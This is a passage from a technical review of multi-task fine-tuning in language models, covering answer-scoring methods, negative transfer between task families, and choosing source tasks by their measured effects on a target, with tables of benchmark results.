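With ordinary scoring, the table tasks beat the curated tasks in four of the five groups. But the untuned model with channel scoring did about as well as the model trained on tables, averaging 43.1 across the five groups against 42.8. The untuned model with ordinary scoring averaged 36.7. Channel scoring and table training also helped in similar groups, with the largest gains in classification and paraphrase. Much of GPT-2's gain from table training may therefore have come from correcting how it ranked the answer options. The similar averages can't prove this, since two different changes can raise a score by the same amount.

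Training on curated tasks added between one and 15 points on top of channel scoring, so it did teach the model something more. Nobody knows whether training on tables would do the same, because Chan and colleagues used only ordinary scoring.

The type of scoring also affects how much variety seems to matter. Min and colleagues trained on two sets of 13 tasks, one with many kinds of task and one with only sentiment, topic and hate-speech classification. Training on the varied set gave results 6.8 points higher with ordinary scoring but only 1.9 points higher with channel scoring.

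### Format and skill in later experiments

The idea that fine-tuning mainly teaches a format is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which kinds of format to use with people. Critics object that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more fine-tuning data than learning a format should require.

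An early test supports the hypothesis. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) fine-tuned T5 models on instructions reduced to a list of the permitted answers, or on misleading examples. Their scores on a measure of overlap with reference answers could still rise from 22 to 46, although the training data contained little information about how to do the tasks.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on one narrow kind of text at a time, then gave them a wide range of requests. A language model judged each answer against one from the same model fine-tuned on 1,030 varied requests. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the narrowly trained model won, where 50 would mean the two were equally good.

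| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 mathematics word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| 571 poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

When asked how the US states got their names, the poetry model gave an ordinary prose answer. Learning to answer requests in general apparently takes very little. Hewitt and colleagues even got a win rate of 24.4% from the untuned Llama model by adding three hand-written rules that made long answers more likely to end, discouraged repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words.

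However, the varied requests still clearly beat every narrow set, with about as many examples as the largest one. In the web-table experiments, where a model only had to choose an option, a narrow set could match a broad one. The benefit of variety may be easier to see when a model has to write the whole answer.

Format also matters when more training follows. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on just eight sums, all of them wrong. One gave 655 + 115 as 26, in the layout the model was supposed to use for its reasoning. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the model solved 69.3% of the test problems in at least one of two attempts. It solved 60.7% when it had started with correct worked solutions, and 35.0% without any fine-tuning. Almost all the other sets of simple sums,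 right or wrong, also led to better results than the worked solutions. The wrong sums can't have taught the model any arithmetic, so the layout must be what helped.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much answer format contributed to the apparent gains of models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. These models put their final answer in a box, and many scoring programs check the box first. A typical model without this training writes "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", which a program that reads only the box marks wrong. When Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that accepts both forms, 82% of the apparent gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics disappeared for four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. For one pair with 32 billion parameters, whose base model already used the box when asked, only about 2% disappeared, though with a wide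 margin of error.

Other results can't be explained by format alone. *How2Everything* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to copies of Olmo 3 7B saved at different points in pretraining. If these two stages taught only a format, the early copies should gain about as much as the late ones. That was roughly true of fine-tuning, which added 3.39 to 5.36 points. But the gain from reinforcement learning rose from 3.56 points for a copy a tenth of the way through pretraining to 20.33 for the fully pretrained copy.

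*MachineLearningLM* (2025) comes closest to repeating the web-table idea on a newer model. It trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on artificial tables and tested it on real ones from fields such as finance and biology. Training raised accuracy from 51.8% to 58.4% with eight solved examples in the prompt, and from 53.9% to 63.1% with 16. The trained model gained more from the extra eight examples than the original did, which suggests it learned to use examples better, not just to format its answers correctly. All the tests were predictions from tables, so they don't show whether this ability carries over to language tasks.

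### Why some narrow sets fail

Some narrow training sets helped much more than others, which is strange if a set's subject hardly matters. Chan and colleagues found no pattern that explains the differences.

Repetition may be one reason some web tables helped less than others. Highly repetitive tables were among the least helpful, and chess was the one narrow set that failed in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments. The chess model wrote almost nothing but chess games, even when asked about US states. They suspect this is partly because most games begin with one of very few moves, so the model could learn to start every answer the same way. Nobody has yet tested this explanation on the web tables.

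Another clue comes from models that work only with tables and have no language pretraining. In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained 88 such models from scratch, each on a single table, using the same task of predicting a hidden column from the others. They then tested each model on 107 other datasets. A model trained only on images of handwritten digits, stored as a table, could predict Californian house prices from solved examples. It had no earlier knowledge to draw on, so it must have learned a general way of using examples. This supports Chan and colleagues' interpretation, at least for tables.

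Shaheen and colleagues also found that a table that was good for one test tended to be good for most others, and that tables from the same field as the test had no advantage. The number of columns was the best predictor of a table's value, while the number of rows hardly mattered. More columns allow more distinct tasks, and when the researchers limited a table to five tasks, the model did little better than guessing. A table on one narrow subject can therefore provide a variety of tasks. But task variety can't fully explain the results for GPT-2, which gained nothing from going beyond 40 table tasks.

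Chan and colleagues also suggest that broad mixtures might do worse because some of their tasks are harmful, citing a finding by Padmakumar and colleagues that a badly chosen training task can lower performance on a target. But they did not test this on their own mixtures by, for instance, retraining without the suspect tasks. When Shaheen and colleagues combined a strong table with a weak one, the result was no worse than with the strong table alone. In one case, the strong table scored 0.918, the weak one 0.777, and the two together 0.919, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A pretrained language model may be more vulnerable, because it already has abilities that a bad task could damage. The two curated datasets that made GPT-2 worse show that this can happen when a model trains on a single task, but not whether the same tasks do harm as a small part of a large mixture.

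## Negative transfer between tasks and task families

Measuring the harm that one task does inside a mixture requires a baseline, and researchers use three different ones.

### Three baselines for the same source

Let *s*(·) be a model's score on the target task, where higher is better. *S* is the source task's training data, *T* is the target task's training data, and *M* is the rest of a mixture. train(*D*) is the model produced by training a fixed starting model on *D* with a fixed method. There are three ways to calculate the transfer from *S*, and transfer is negative when the result is below zero.

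| Baseline | Transfer from *S* |
|---|---|
| Untuned model | *s*(train(*S*)) − *s*(untuned) |
| Target alone | *s*(train(*S*, *T*)) − *s*(train(*T*)) |
| Mixture without the source | *s*(train(*M*, *S*)) − *s*(train(*M*)) |

The untuned model is often easy to beat because many kinds of fine-tuning teach the answer format. A source can therefore beat the untuned model and still be a poor choice compared with other sources.

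Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, made the comparison with the target alone into a formal definition. They use the expected error *R* on the target, so a higher value is worse, and transfer from *S* is negative when

*R*(*A*(*S*, *T*)) > *R*(*A*(∅, *T*))

Both sides must use the same training algorithm *A*. If the right-hand side were instead the best result any method could get from the target data, a worse score on the left might be due to the algorithm rather than the source data.

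Wang, Dai and colleagues studied image classifiers, but their points apply more widely. One is that whether transfer counts as negative depends on how much target data there is. With none, the baseline is little better than guessing, so hardly any source can make it worse, but with plenty, even a source that differs only slightly from the target can hurt. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) notes that this baseline can't be computed without labelled target data.

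A developer deciding whether to drop a task from a mixture needs the third baseline. *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Fine-Tuning in Code-Related Tasks* (2026) gives an example in which the three source tasks are code generation, summarization and translation. Leaving out translation raised the score for summarizing Python by 19.7%, while leaving out generation lowered it by 24.9%. Translation therefore hurt performance on this target, and generation helped it. Under a fixed budget, this comparison measures the source task against the extra examples that replace it.

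Whether a mixture shows negative transfer can depend on the baseline. In Siboni and Rostami's experiments on neuroscience papers, one interfering source cancelled most of the gain from the other sources on two of the three reasoning targets. Yet the uniform mixture, which included that source, could still score slightly above the untuned model. A comparison with only the untuned model would then have shown no negative transfer.

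### Three groups of source tasks

Padmakumar, Lausen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Task Transferability in Large-Scale Multi-Task Learning*, tested directly whether a few related tasks can replace a large mixture. They sorted 29 source tasks into three groups by format:

- sequence labelling, where the model labels every word, for instance as part of a person's name (15 tasks)
- classification, where it gives one label to a whole text (8 tasks)
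- question answering, where it marks the answer in a passage (6 tasks)

They trained XLM-RoBERTa, a pretrained model that labels text rather than generating it, on each of the seven possible combinations of groups. They then fine-tuned each resulting model separately on 12 new target tasks, four from each group, and repeated this five times. The table shows the average scores.

| Source groups | Source tasks | Sequence labelling | Classification | Question answering | All targets |
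|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80.1 | 68.1 | 56.7 | 68.3 |
| Sequence labelling | 15 | 80.8 | 67.4 | 45.2 | 64.5 |
| Classification | 8 | 72.4 | 71.4 | 61.1 | 68.3 |
| Question answering | 6 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| Labelling and classification | 23 | 79.5 | 70.4 | 57.6 | 69.1 |
| Labelling and question answering | 21 | 80.2 | 70.1 | 75.5 | 75.6 |
| Question answering and classification | 14 | 77.4 | 70.1 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
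| All three | 29 | 80.8 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 76.5 |

The first row is the baseline, from models trained on each target task alone. Models trained first on sequence labelling scored 11.5 points below it on question answering, even though they also trained on the same target examples. Just over half of this loss comes from one target, a set of deliberately misleading reading questions, where the score fell from 47.1 to 22.3. The apparent harm from question answering to classification is less certain, because nearly all of it comes from a single target on which repeated runs had a standard deviation of more than 10 points.

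The evidence that training on a few related tasks helps is weaker than the evidence that training on poorly chosen tasks hurts. On question answering, the six related tasks scored 75.3 and the full mixture 75.7, and each did better on two of the four targets. The related group and the full mixture tied on sequence labelling, and the related group was 1.6 points behind on classification. The full mixture also gave the most consistent results between runs. The related group's advantage was shorter training time, since one pass through the question-answering data took 2,237 seconds, compared with 4,884 for the full mixture.

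The question-answering group came within half a point of the full mixture with roughly a quarter of the data (about 436,000 examples, compared with 1.6 million). With equal amounts of data it might have scored higher than the full mixture, but Padmakumar and colleagues did not test that. The amount of data can't explain why other groups did so badly, though. The classification group had more than twice as many examples as the question-answering group, and it left the question-answering score 14 points lower.

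In the same results, a harmful source can become harmless when combined with certain other tasks. Sequence labelling lowered the question-answering score by 11.5 points when it was the only source. When Padmakumar and colleagues added it to the classification group, the score fell by about 3.5 points, and when they added it to the question-answering group, the score rose by 0.2. Perhaps the question-answering examples preserved the abilities that labelling alone would have damaged. Testing sequence labelling alone would have greatly overstated its harm in a mixture that already contained relevant tasks.

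### Do fewer than 15 tasks always hurt?

An earlier result suggested that the number of tasks decides whether multi-task training helps. In *Muppet*, Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues (2021) added a stage of training on many tasks, which they called pre-finetuning, between pretraining and fine-tuning. Their full collection had 46 datasets and 4.8 million examples. To study scale, they trained copies of RoBERTa, a pretrained model of the same kind as XLM-RoBERTa, on smaller collections of 10 to 40 datasets, then fine-tuned each copy on five target datasets.

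On four of the five targets, the smallest collections of datasets gave worse results than fine-tuning RoBERTa directly on the target. Scores passed this baseline somewhere between 10 and 25 datasets, depending on the target, and kept rising. On the fifth, the entailment test RTE, scores improved from the start. Aghajanyan and colleagues concluded that earlier multi-task training had disappointed because it used too few tasks.

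All five targets were among the first ten source datasets, so the small collections did harm even though they contained the target. But Aghajanyan and colleagues added the datasets in only one order, so, as with T0 and FLAN, the recovery may be due to which datasets were added next rather than how many.

Padmakumar and colleagues' results make a general threshold unlikely. Six question-answering tasks raised the score on unseen question answering by almost 19 points, and eight classification tasks raised the classification score by about three. The 23 sequence-labelling and classification tasks, well past the supposed threshold, raised the question-answering score by less than a point. The two studies are compatible if a small collection usually hurts when nobody has matched it to the target, since a large one is more likely to contain something relevant.

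The full Muppet collection did not help everywhere either. On HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test, it raised the smaller RoBERTa's score from 65.1 to 69.0 but lowered the score of BART, another pretrained model, from 84.1 to 75.9. BART's scores also fell on two other commonsense tests. Since the source tasks were the same for both models, these results support the view that negative transfer depends on the model and training method as well as the data.

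Training on many tasks also worked better when Aghajanyan and colleagues mixed the tasks within each batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the weights. With 35 tasks, mixed batches did better than training on one dataset after another or drawing each batch from a single dataset and randomizing the order of the batches. Some reports of negative transfer may therefore partly reflect how the experimenters ordered their examples.

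### Eight families in pairs

Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021) measured transfer between families more systematically in *ExT5*. They chose eight families of three datasets each and fine-tuned a small T5 model on each family alone and on every pair, drawing half of the training examples from each family in the pair. The eight families form 28 pairs, and measuring the effect on both members of each pair gives 56 relations.

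The pair models trained for 200,000 steps, which amounts to about 100,000 steps on each family. Aribandi and colleagues therefore compared them with the single-family models at two points. After 100,000 steps, a single-family model had seen as much of its own family's data as the pair model had. After 200,000, it had used as much computation. The pair model did worse in 21 of the 56 relations at equal data and in 38 at equal computation. (A count from the paper's rounded averages gives 22 and 40.)

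A loss in the equal-data count means that the partner's examples did damage, whereas a loss in the equal-computation count may only mean that training on more of the family's own examples would have worked better. Closed-book question answering scored 14.7 after 100,000 steps on its own data and 20.0 after 200,000. With commonsense reasoning as a partner it scored 16.5, which is a gain at equal data but a loss at equal computation.

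Summarization was the worst partner, lowering the scores of five of the other seven families at equal data, although classification lost only 0.04 points. The largest loss was in closed-book question answering, which fell from 14.7 to 7.8. Commonsense reasoning scored lower with every partner. Semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a formal query, improved with every partner, rising from 72.1 to between 75.2 and 78.3. Some of its datasets are very small, which fits the argument that other tasks are less likely to hurt a target task with little data of its own. Aghajanyan and colleagues also saw their largest gains on small datasets.

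Two task families could also have opposite effects on each other, with training on parsing lowering commonsense scores and training on commonsense raising parsing scores. Scores within a family do not always improve together either. Among the dialogue datasets, models that did better on one containing conversations with a digital assistant tended to do worse on another containing conversations about Wikipedia topics.

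### Choosing pretraining tasks from the pair results

If pairwise results show which families help others, keeping only those families should produce a better mixture. Aribandi and colleagues tried this for pretraining on a mix of supervised tasks and ordinary web text. They ranked the families by their average effect on the others and kept the best four: entailment, commonsense reasoning, classification and closed-book question answering. These four contain 48 of the 107 tasks in their collection.

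They pretrained a model on this selection, fine-tuned it on SuperGLUE and averaged its scores on the eight tests. They did the same for other collections. The last column below gives the averages recalculated without COPA, a test of cause-and-effect reasoning.

| Supervised tasks in pretraining | SuperGLUE average | Average without COPA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 78.4 |
| 48 from the most helpful families | 76.4 | 76.6 |
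| 55 at random (average of three sets) | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| All 107 | 79.9 | 80.8 |

The selected mixture scored lower than the random ones, and much lower than the full collection. Its small lead over using no supervised tasks comes entirely from COPA, where the score rose from 60 to 75. On the other seven tests, it scored 1.8 points lower. The 60 looks like an unlucky result, since a model without supervised tasks scored 72 on COPA in a run with smaller batches.

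One weakness of the selection was that it ranked families by how they compared with the average partner in percentage terms, which gave closed-book question answering a lot of influence because its scores are so low. That target alone accounts for more than three-quarters of summarization's average deficit of 6.9%. Aribandi and colleagues also wanted a mixture that would help with many kinds of target, and they point out that a search aimed at SuperGLUE would have looked different. Their result is therefore not evidence against choosing tasks for a known target.

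### How much of the full collection's lead is due to its size?

The 107-task model had another advantage over models trained on smaller collections, because its training tasks include all eight SuperGLUE tasks. A random set of 55 contains about four of them on average. Models trained on more tasks have therefore usually trained on more of the test tasks, so the curve can't be used to separate that effect from the effect of the number of tasks.

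Aribandi and colleagues removed the SuperGLUE tasks from the collection, pretrained a larger model for 200,000 steps and then fine-tuned it on SuperGLUE. It scored 85.3, against 83.8 for the same model pretrained without supervised tasks, so broad pretraining helped even without the tested tasks. But this comparison doesn't show that the full collection would still beat the 48 selected tasks if neither contained any SuperGLUE data.

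A difference in training length may have widened the gap further. The 107-task model's scores on all eight tests match those of the finished ExT5 model, and the no-task model's match those of the finished T5. The paper lists a million steps of 2,048 examples each for the finished models, but 524,000 steps of at most 512 examples for the comparison of task counts, or about an eighth as much data. The models at the two ends of the curve therefore seem to have trained for longer than those in between. Scores on ReCoRD, a reading test, support this. They are about 80 with no tasks and with 107, but between 75 and 77 with 30, 48, 55 and 80 tasks, a pattern that the number of tasks alone is unlikely to produce.

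The comparisons among the smaller collections are more reliable. With batches of 512 examples, random sets of 30, 55 and 80 tasks scored 75.8, 77.0 and 77.6, so adding tasks seemed to help. The 48 selected tasks scored 0.6 points lower than the random 55. That gap is too small to conclude that the selection was worse than a random one, but it wasn't better.

Batch size also mattered. With 128 examples per batch, the score was 74.1 for 30 tasks, 75.8 for 55, 75.3 for 80 and 75.6 for 107, compared with 75.4 for no tasks. Aribandi and colleagues suggest that different tasks pull the weights in different directions and that a larger batch averages out some of this noise. They add that larger batches can help with a single task too.

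### Why harm in fine-tuning may not carry over to pretraining

The pretraining experiments used more tasks than the pair experiments, and they also mixed in two passages of web text for every supervised example. Without the web text, when Aribandi and colleagues pretrained on the 107 tasks alone, the SuperGLUE average was only 65.0, far below the 76.1 for web text alone.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) offers an explanation of what the general text does. Researchers at the company DatologyAI mixed specialized data, such as music notation, into the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model, and the surrounding web text limited how far the model could memorize the specialized data. A model that had read the music data about 33 times in pretraining overfitted less during later fine-tuning, and forgot less of its general knowledge, than a model seeing the data for the first time. A model fine-tuned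 on just two task families lacks this protection. That could be why closed-book question answering, which depends on facts learned in pretraining, suffered so much when paired with summarization.

A more direct test compared adding the same 107 tasks during pretraining, which gave the score of 79.9, with training on them after pretraining, as in Muppet, which gave 78.1. Both beat the 76.1 of the model without these tasks. Training on many families after pretraining is therefore not harmful in itself, even though training on many of the pairs was. One possible reason for the difference is that these models were fine-tuned on SuperGLUE before the test, while the pair models were not fine-tuned on their targets. Such fine-tuning can repair some damage, although it did not repair all of it in Padmakumar and colleagues' experiments.

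*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows the difference between the stages in a much simpler setting. Small networks learned seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three, without ever seeing the cities' coordinates. One network learned all seven tasks together, including judging whether two lines between cities cross, which a network could not learn when trained on that task alone.

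Park then used fine-tuning to add 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, with training examples from one or two of the tasks, and tested whether the network could use the new cities in all seven. Pairs that included the distance task tended to do worse than the better of their two tasks alone, when they should have done at least as well. The network had stored the new cities separately from its map of the real ones. When the invented cities were included in pretraining, the network placed them as accurately as any others, even with the distance task in the mixture. So the same task can be harmless in pretraining and harmful in fine-tuning, at least in small networks with artificial data.

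Results also depend on when the model is tested. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept the total amount of music data fixed but moved more of it from a later stage into pretraining. This made the model slightly worse at predicting music immediately after training on it, but better at predicting music after further fine-tuning on chemistry. Testing only before the chemistry fine-tuning would have made the early data look harmful.

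A larger experiment seems to show that breadth helps in pretraining and hurts in fine-tuning. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, a fifth of them from reasoning datasets. After pretraining, the average score was 64.1 with a large, varied dataset and 55.0 with a smaller, narrower dataset of carefully selected solutions. In fine-tuning the order reversed, and the varied data scored 31.5 against 45.0 for the narrow data.

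However, the two datasets also differ in quality and answer length. Akter and colleagues took the model that had seen the varied dataset in pretraining and fine-tuned it on only the long answers from that dataset. Its average rose from 32.8 to 42.7, not far from the 46.7 it reached with the narrow data. Most of the narrow set's advantage in fine-tuning therefore probably came from its long, detailed solutions. Fine-tuning on the narrow data also led to worse instruction following, with an average score of 43.6 across the models pretrained with reasoning data, compared with 54.6 after fine-tuning on the varied data.

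## Task count and task identity

Average accuracy on new tasks often rises as researchers add training tasks, and developers commonly conclude that they should train on every task they have. That conclusion follows if three premises hold:

1. Across the mixtures that researchers have tested, average accuracy rises with the number of source tasks.
2. The developer's own target task follows the same trend.
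3. If adding tasks helps on average, adding any particular task helps.

The experiments with large collections support the first premise well. The second holds for only some targets. The third is false, because an average can rise while some of the tasks in it do harm.

### An example with four sources

Suppose a developer has four source tasks, A, B, C and D, which change accuracy on the target by +4, +3, +2 and −5 points. Suppose also that the effects add, so A and B together give +7. The table covers all 15 possible mixtures.

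| Sources in the mixture | Possible mixtures | Average change | Best mixture | Worst mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +1 | +4 (A) | −5 (D) |
| 2 | 6 | +2 | +7 (A, B) | −3 (C, D) |
| 3 | 4 | +3 | +9 (A, B, C) | 0 (B, C, D) |
| 4 | 1 | +4 | +4 | +4 |

Tasks A, B and C together gain 9 points, but adding D lowers the gain to 4. A graph of the average gain by number of tasks would still look like good evidence for using all four, because the average rises by one point per task. That slope is the average of the four effects, (4 + 3 + 2 − 5)/4.

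When a researcher adds the tasks in a single fixed order, the same effects can produce very different curves depending on the order chosen. Starting with D and then adding C, B and A gives −5, −3, 0 and +4, so the curve rises with every task after the first, which seems to confirm the advice. Starting with A and then adding B, C and D gives +4, +7, +9 and +4.

The average is still useful to a developer who can't tell D from the other sources. Three sources picked at random gain 3 points on average and all four gain 4, so that developer does best to use all four. The same is true if the tasks are interchangeable, like the letter-replacement rules in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because there is no task like D to leave out.

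### Eight task types from one set of papers

Siboni and Rostami measured how much individual source tasks help or hurt, using 751 fine-tuning runs. They used five sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The eight task types were definitions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice with one right answer, multiple choice with several, matching terms to definitions, causal explanations, critiques of a study's methods, and multi-hop questions, which require two pieces of evidence. Every run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among its source tasks, with none from the target task.

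For each target they fitted a simple additive model:

accuracy = *μ* + Σ *β*ₛ*z*ₛ + error

Here *z*ₛ is 1 if the mixture contains source *s* and 0 if it doesn't, *β*ₛ is the effect of including that source, and *μ* is a constant. Because the budget is fixed, *β*ₛ includes the cost of taking examples away from the other sources. The next table gives the effects on multi-hop questions for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. (The paper lists effects relative to the average source, which lowers accuracy by 0.17 points. The table adds that average back.)

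| Source | Effect on multi-hop accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Definitions | +5.1 |
| Causal explanations | +2.4 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | +1.1 |
| Term matching | +0.6 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | −0.2 |
| Multiple choice, several answers | −0.3 |
| Critiques | −9.9 |

Critiques are the one source that interferes with this target, and they lower the score by more than the four helpful sources together raise it. Comparing two mixtures directly shows this. The mixture of all sources except critiques scored 32.1% on multi-hop questions, while the uniform mixture, which includes critiques, scored 22.0%. Including critiques also cut each of the other six sources from 1,000 examples to about 857, but that is unlikely to explain a ten-point drop.

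Nobody knows why critiques are so harmful here. Answer length doesn't seem to explain it, since its correlation with effect was only 0.05 over all sources and targets. Critiques have the longest reference answers of the eight types, averaging 37 words, but the multi-hop type has answers almost as long and was among the most helpful sources for other targets.

### Why the number of tasks has no separate effect in the data

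Someone might still suspect that variety is good in itself, apart from what each task contributes. To represent this, add a bonus of *γ* points for every source in the mixture. If *d* is the number of sources, the formula becomes:

accuracy = *μ* + Σ *β*ₛ*z*ₛ + *γd* + error

Siboni and Rostami prove that no data of this kind can determine *γ*. The number of sources is the sum of the *z*ₛ, so adding a constant *c* to every *β*ₛ and subtracting *c* from *γ* leaves the prediction for every mixture unchanged. In the four-source example, the sources could contribute +4, +3, +2 and −5 with no bonus for variety, or +3, +2, +1 and −6 with a bonus of one point per source. With the bonus, A, B and C give 3 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 9 and all four give 0 + 4 = 4, the same totals as without it. "More tasks help" and "the average task helps" are therefore the same claim, as long as each task may have its own effect.

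The proof doesn't show whether variety has value of its own. To decide whether to add a source, a developer needs only *β*ₛ + *γ*, the total change from adding it, which the data determine. Adding source D lowers the score by five points either way.

The proof also shows that a straight line fitted to the usual graph of accuracy against number of tasks has a slope equal to a weighted average of the sources' effects. This is an ordinary average if every source appears equally often at every size. Across 12 combinations of model, corpus and target, the slopes and the average effects had a correlation of 0.90.

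The effect of the number of sources can differ from the average effect of each source when the design is unbalanced. Average multi-hop accuracy on the largest Qwen3 rose from 24.7% with one source to 32.1% with six, although the average source slightly lowered it. This happened because the only six-source mixture without multi-hop questions also happened to leave out critiques.

Accuracy on definitions fell from 32.0% with one source to 29.0% with six, so the second premise fails for this target. That premise would have misled a developer who had seen only the curve for causal explanations, where accuracy rose from 21.3% to 36.4%.

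Siboni and Rostami also compared how well the identity of a mixture's sources and their number predict accuracy on a given target. They predicted each mixture's accuracy using a statistical model fitted to all the other mixtures. On the largest Qwen3, the identity of the sources explained 0.77 of the variance in accuracy, while their number alone explained 0.11. On the Mistral model, the figures were 0.75 and less than 0.01. A list of sources also reveals their number, which gave the predictions based on identity an advantage. But if all sources had had similar effects, the number alone would have predicted accuracy about as well.

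The sources' effects are not purely additive, although the four-source example assumed they were. Including a joint effect for each pair of sources raised the share of variance explained to 0.84 on Qwen3 and 0.85 on Mistral. Most of the predictable variation comes from the sources' separate effects, and a smaller part comes from how they combine.

### Five tasks at four budgets

According to Siboni and Rostami, Jung and Jung also varied the data budget, training on every subset of five tasks at four budgets. The tasks were programming, mathematics, history questions, grammar correction and creative writing, which they extracted automatically from unlabelled instruction data using a few seed instructions. Programming and mathematics worked well together, while programming and creative writing interfered with each other.

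Their finding that larger budgets favoured more tasks could mean that variety becomes more valuable with more data or, as Siboni and Rostami point out, that the average source's effect changed. With a small budget, adding a second task takes away examples that the first task still needs, but with a large budget the first task may have little left to gain from those examples, so losing them does less harm.

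Jung and Jung also tested their models on the same five tasks they trained on, so each task added to the mixture provided direct training for one of the tests. A held-out task would not get this benefit. Their results are therefore more relevant to building a model for several known tasks than to whether broad training helps with new ones.

### Choosing sources by their measured effects

If the effects are real, dropping the harmful sources should help in new training runs. Siboni and Rostami kept every source with a positive *β*ₛ and recorded the predicted gain over the uniform mixture before training on either mixture for the test. On multi-hop questions, the largest Qwen3 model scored 20% before fine-tuning, 22% with the uniform mixture and 34% with the selected one. On critiques, the scores were 7%, 8% and 16%.

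They made eight such predictions, including two on a second corpus, and these missed the measured gains by 2.3 points on average. Predicting no change would have missed by 6.2 points. Predicting from the number of sources would have missed by 9.3 points, because every selected mixture had fewer sources than the uniform one and a rising curve implies that fewer sources are worse. Six of the eight selected mixtures gained. The other two, both for causal explanations, lost about a point, which could be noise.

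For multi-hop questions and critiques, the narrower mixtures did well mainly because they left out one interfering task. Dropping it accounted for at least three-quarters of the predicted gain. The selected mixture for critiques on the Mistral model kept six of the seven sources and still gained 8.6 points.

The next table compares several ways of choosing sources, in points above the uniform mixture. "Ranked alone" orders the sources by the target score each produced when used alone, an approach from an earlier project, TaskWeb. "Most similar" picks the sources whose questions and answers are closest to the target's, according to a model that represents meaning as numbers. Both keep as many sources as the method based on measured effects.

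| Model and target | Measured effects | Best single source | Ranked alone | Most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, causal explanations | +1.2 | +3.6 | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3, multi-hop | +13.2 | +14.6 | +10.5 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3, critiques | +8.6 | +6.5 | +8.0 | +0.5 |
| Mistral, causal explanations | +2.2 | +4.3 | +2.5 | +0.8 |
| Mistral, multi-hop | +17.2 | +16.8 | +17.4 | +7.6 |
| Mistral, critiques | +7.8 | +6.3 | +7.7 | +0.3 |

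A single well-chosen source beat all seven together in every row, and in three rows it also beat the more elaborate selection. But each figure comes from one run per mixture, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little. Three of the six single-source models also failed an automatic check for cut-off, repetitive or nearly empty answers on at least one task.

Selecting sources by similarity did worst on critiques, where it chose multi-hop questions, the source that interferes with that target. Selecting too many sources can also hurt. When Siboni and Rostami used similarity to select five sources instead of four for multi-hop questions on Qwen3, the fifth was critiques, and the lead over the uniform mixture fell from 10.1 points to 0.3. On the Mistral model, the three-source mixture chosen by similarity left out critiques, but it also left out definitions, the most helpful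 source.

### How far these results go

These gains depend on an automatic scoring rule. For the open-ended tasks, no person judged the answers, and an answer counts as correct if its numerical representation is close enough to that of a reference answer written by GPT-5-mini. An answer of several sentences gets two chances to pass, while a single-sentence answer often gets only one, so a change in style could change the score. When Siboni and Rostami counted only single-sentence answers, the two largest gains barely changed (from 13.8 to 13.2 points and from 11.9 to 11.4). The Mistral model's gain on critiques disappeared, but the check is unreliable in that case because the model gave almost no single-sentence answers under the uniform mixture.

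Narrower mixtures also contain more examples from each source, in this case 1.2 to 2.3 times as many. Siboni and Rostami never held the number of examples per source fixed while varying the sources. The extra examples can't explain everything, though. Three-source mixtures chosen by similarity had at least as many examples per source as those chosen by measured effect, but scored 3.4 to 9.7 points lower on multi-hop questions and critiques.

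They also scored the trial and final runs on the same questions. The final runs were new, but the selection could have suited those questions slightly better than it would suit others of the same kind.

The selected mixtures also lost 2.4 points on the other tasks, and the best single sources lost another 2.7. A developer who needs all eight skills might therefore still prefer the uniform mixture.

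The effects were similar across models, with a correlation of 0.88 between those measured on Qwen3 and Mistral. Mixtures chosen using the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 beat the uniform mixture in 11 of 12 tests on the four smaller sizes, by 4.4 points on average. Effects measured on a second corpus, of 951 cancer-immunotherapy abstracts, agreed less with those from the first, with correlations of 0.55 for Qwen3 and 0.28 for Mistral. In a separate check on the second corpus, choosing the mixture by measured effects did half a point worse than using the widest available mixture. The second corpus had about a tenth as many test questions and far fewer training examples, so the weak agreement may reflect noise as much as the different subject.

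Finally, the order of training sources can also affect the result. Siboni and Rostami trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on a block of definitions and a block of critiques, in both orders. With the same examples, it scored 9.6 points higher on multi-hop questions when the definitions came last. They had predicted that putting the more helpful source last would generally improve results, but this was the only one of the five pairs of sources they tested where it did.

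### When help goes only one way

A source task that helps one target can hurt another, so one list of good source tasks may not work for every target. Two tasks can even affect each other in opposite ways. On the largest Qwen3, adding definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.1 points, while adding multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. Yet multi-hop questions were the best source for causal explanations.

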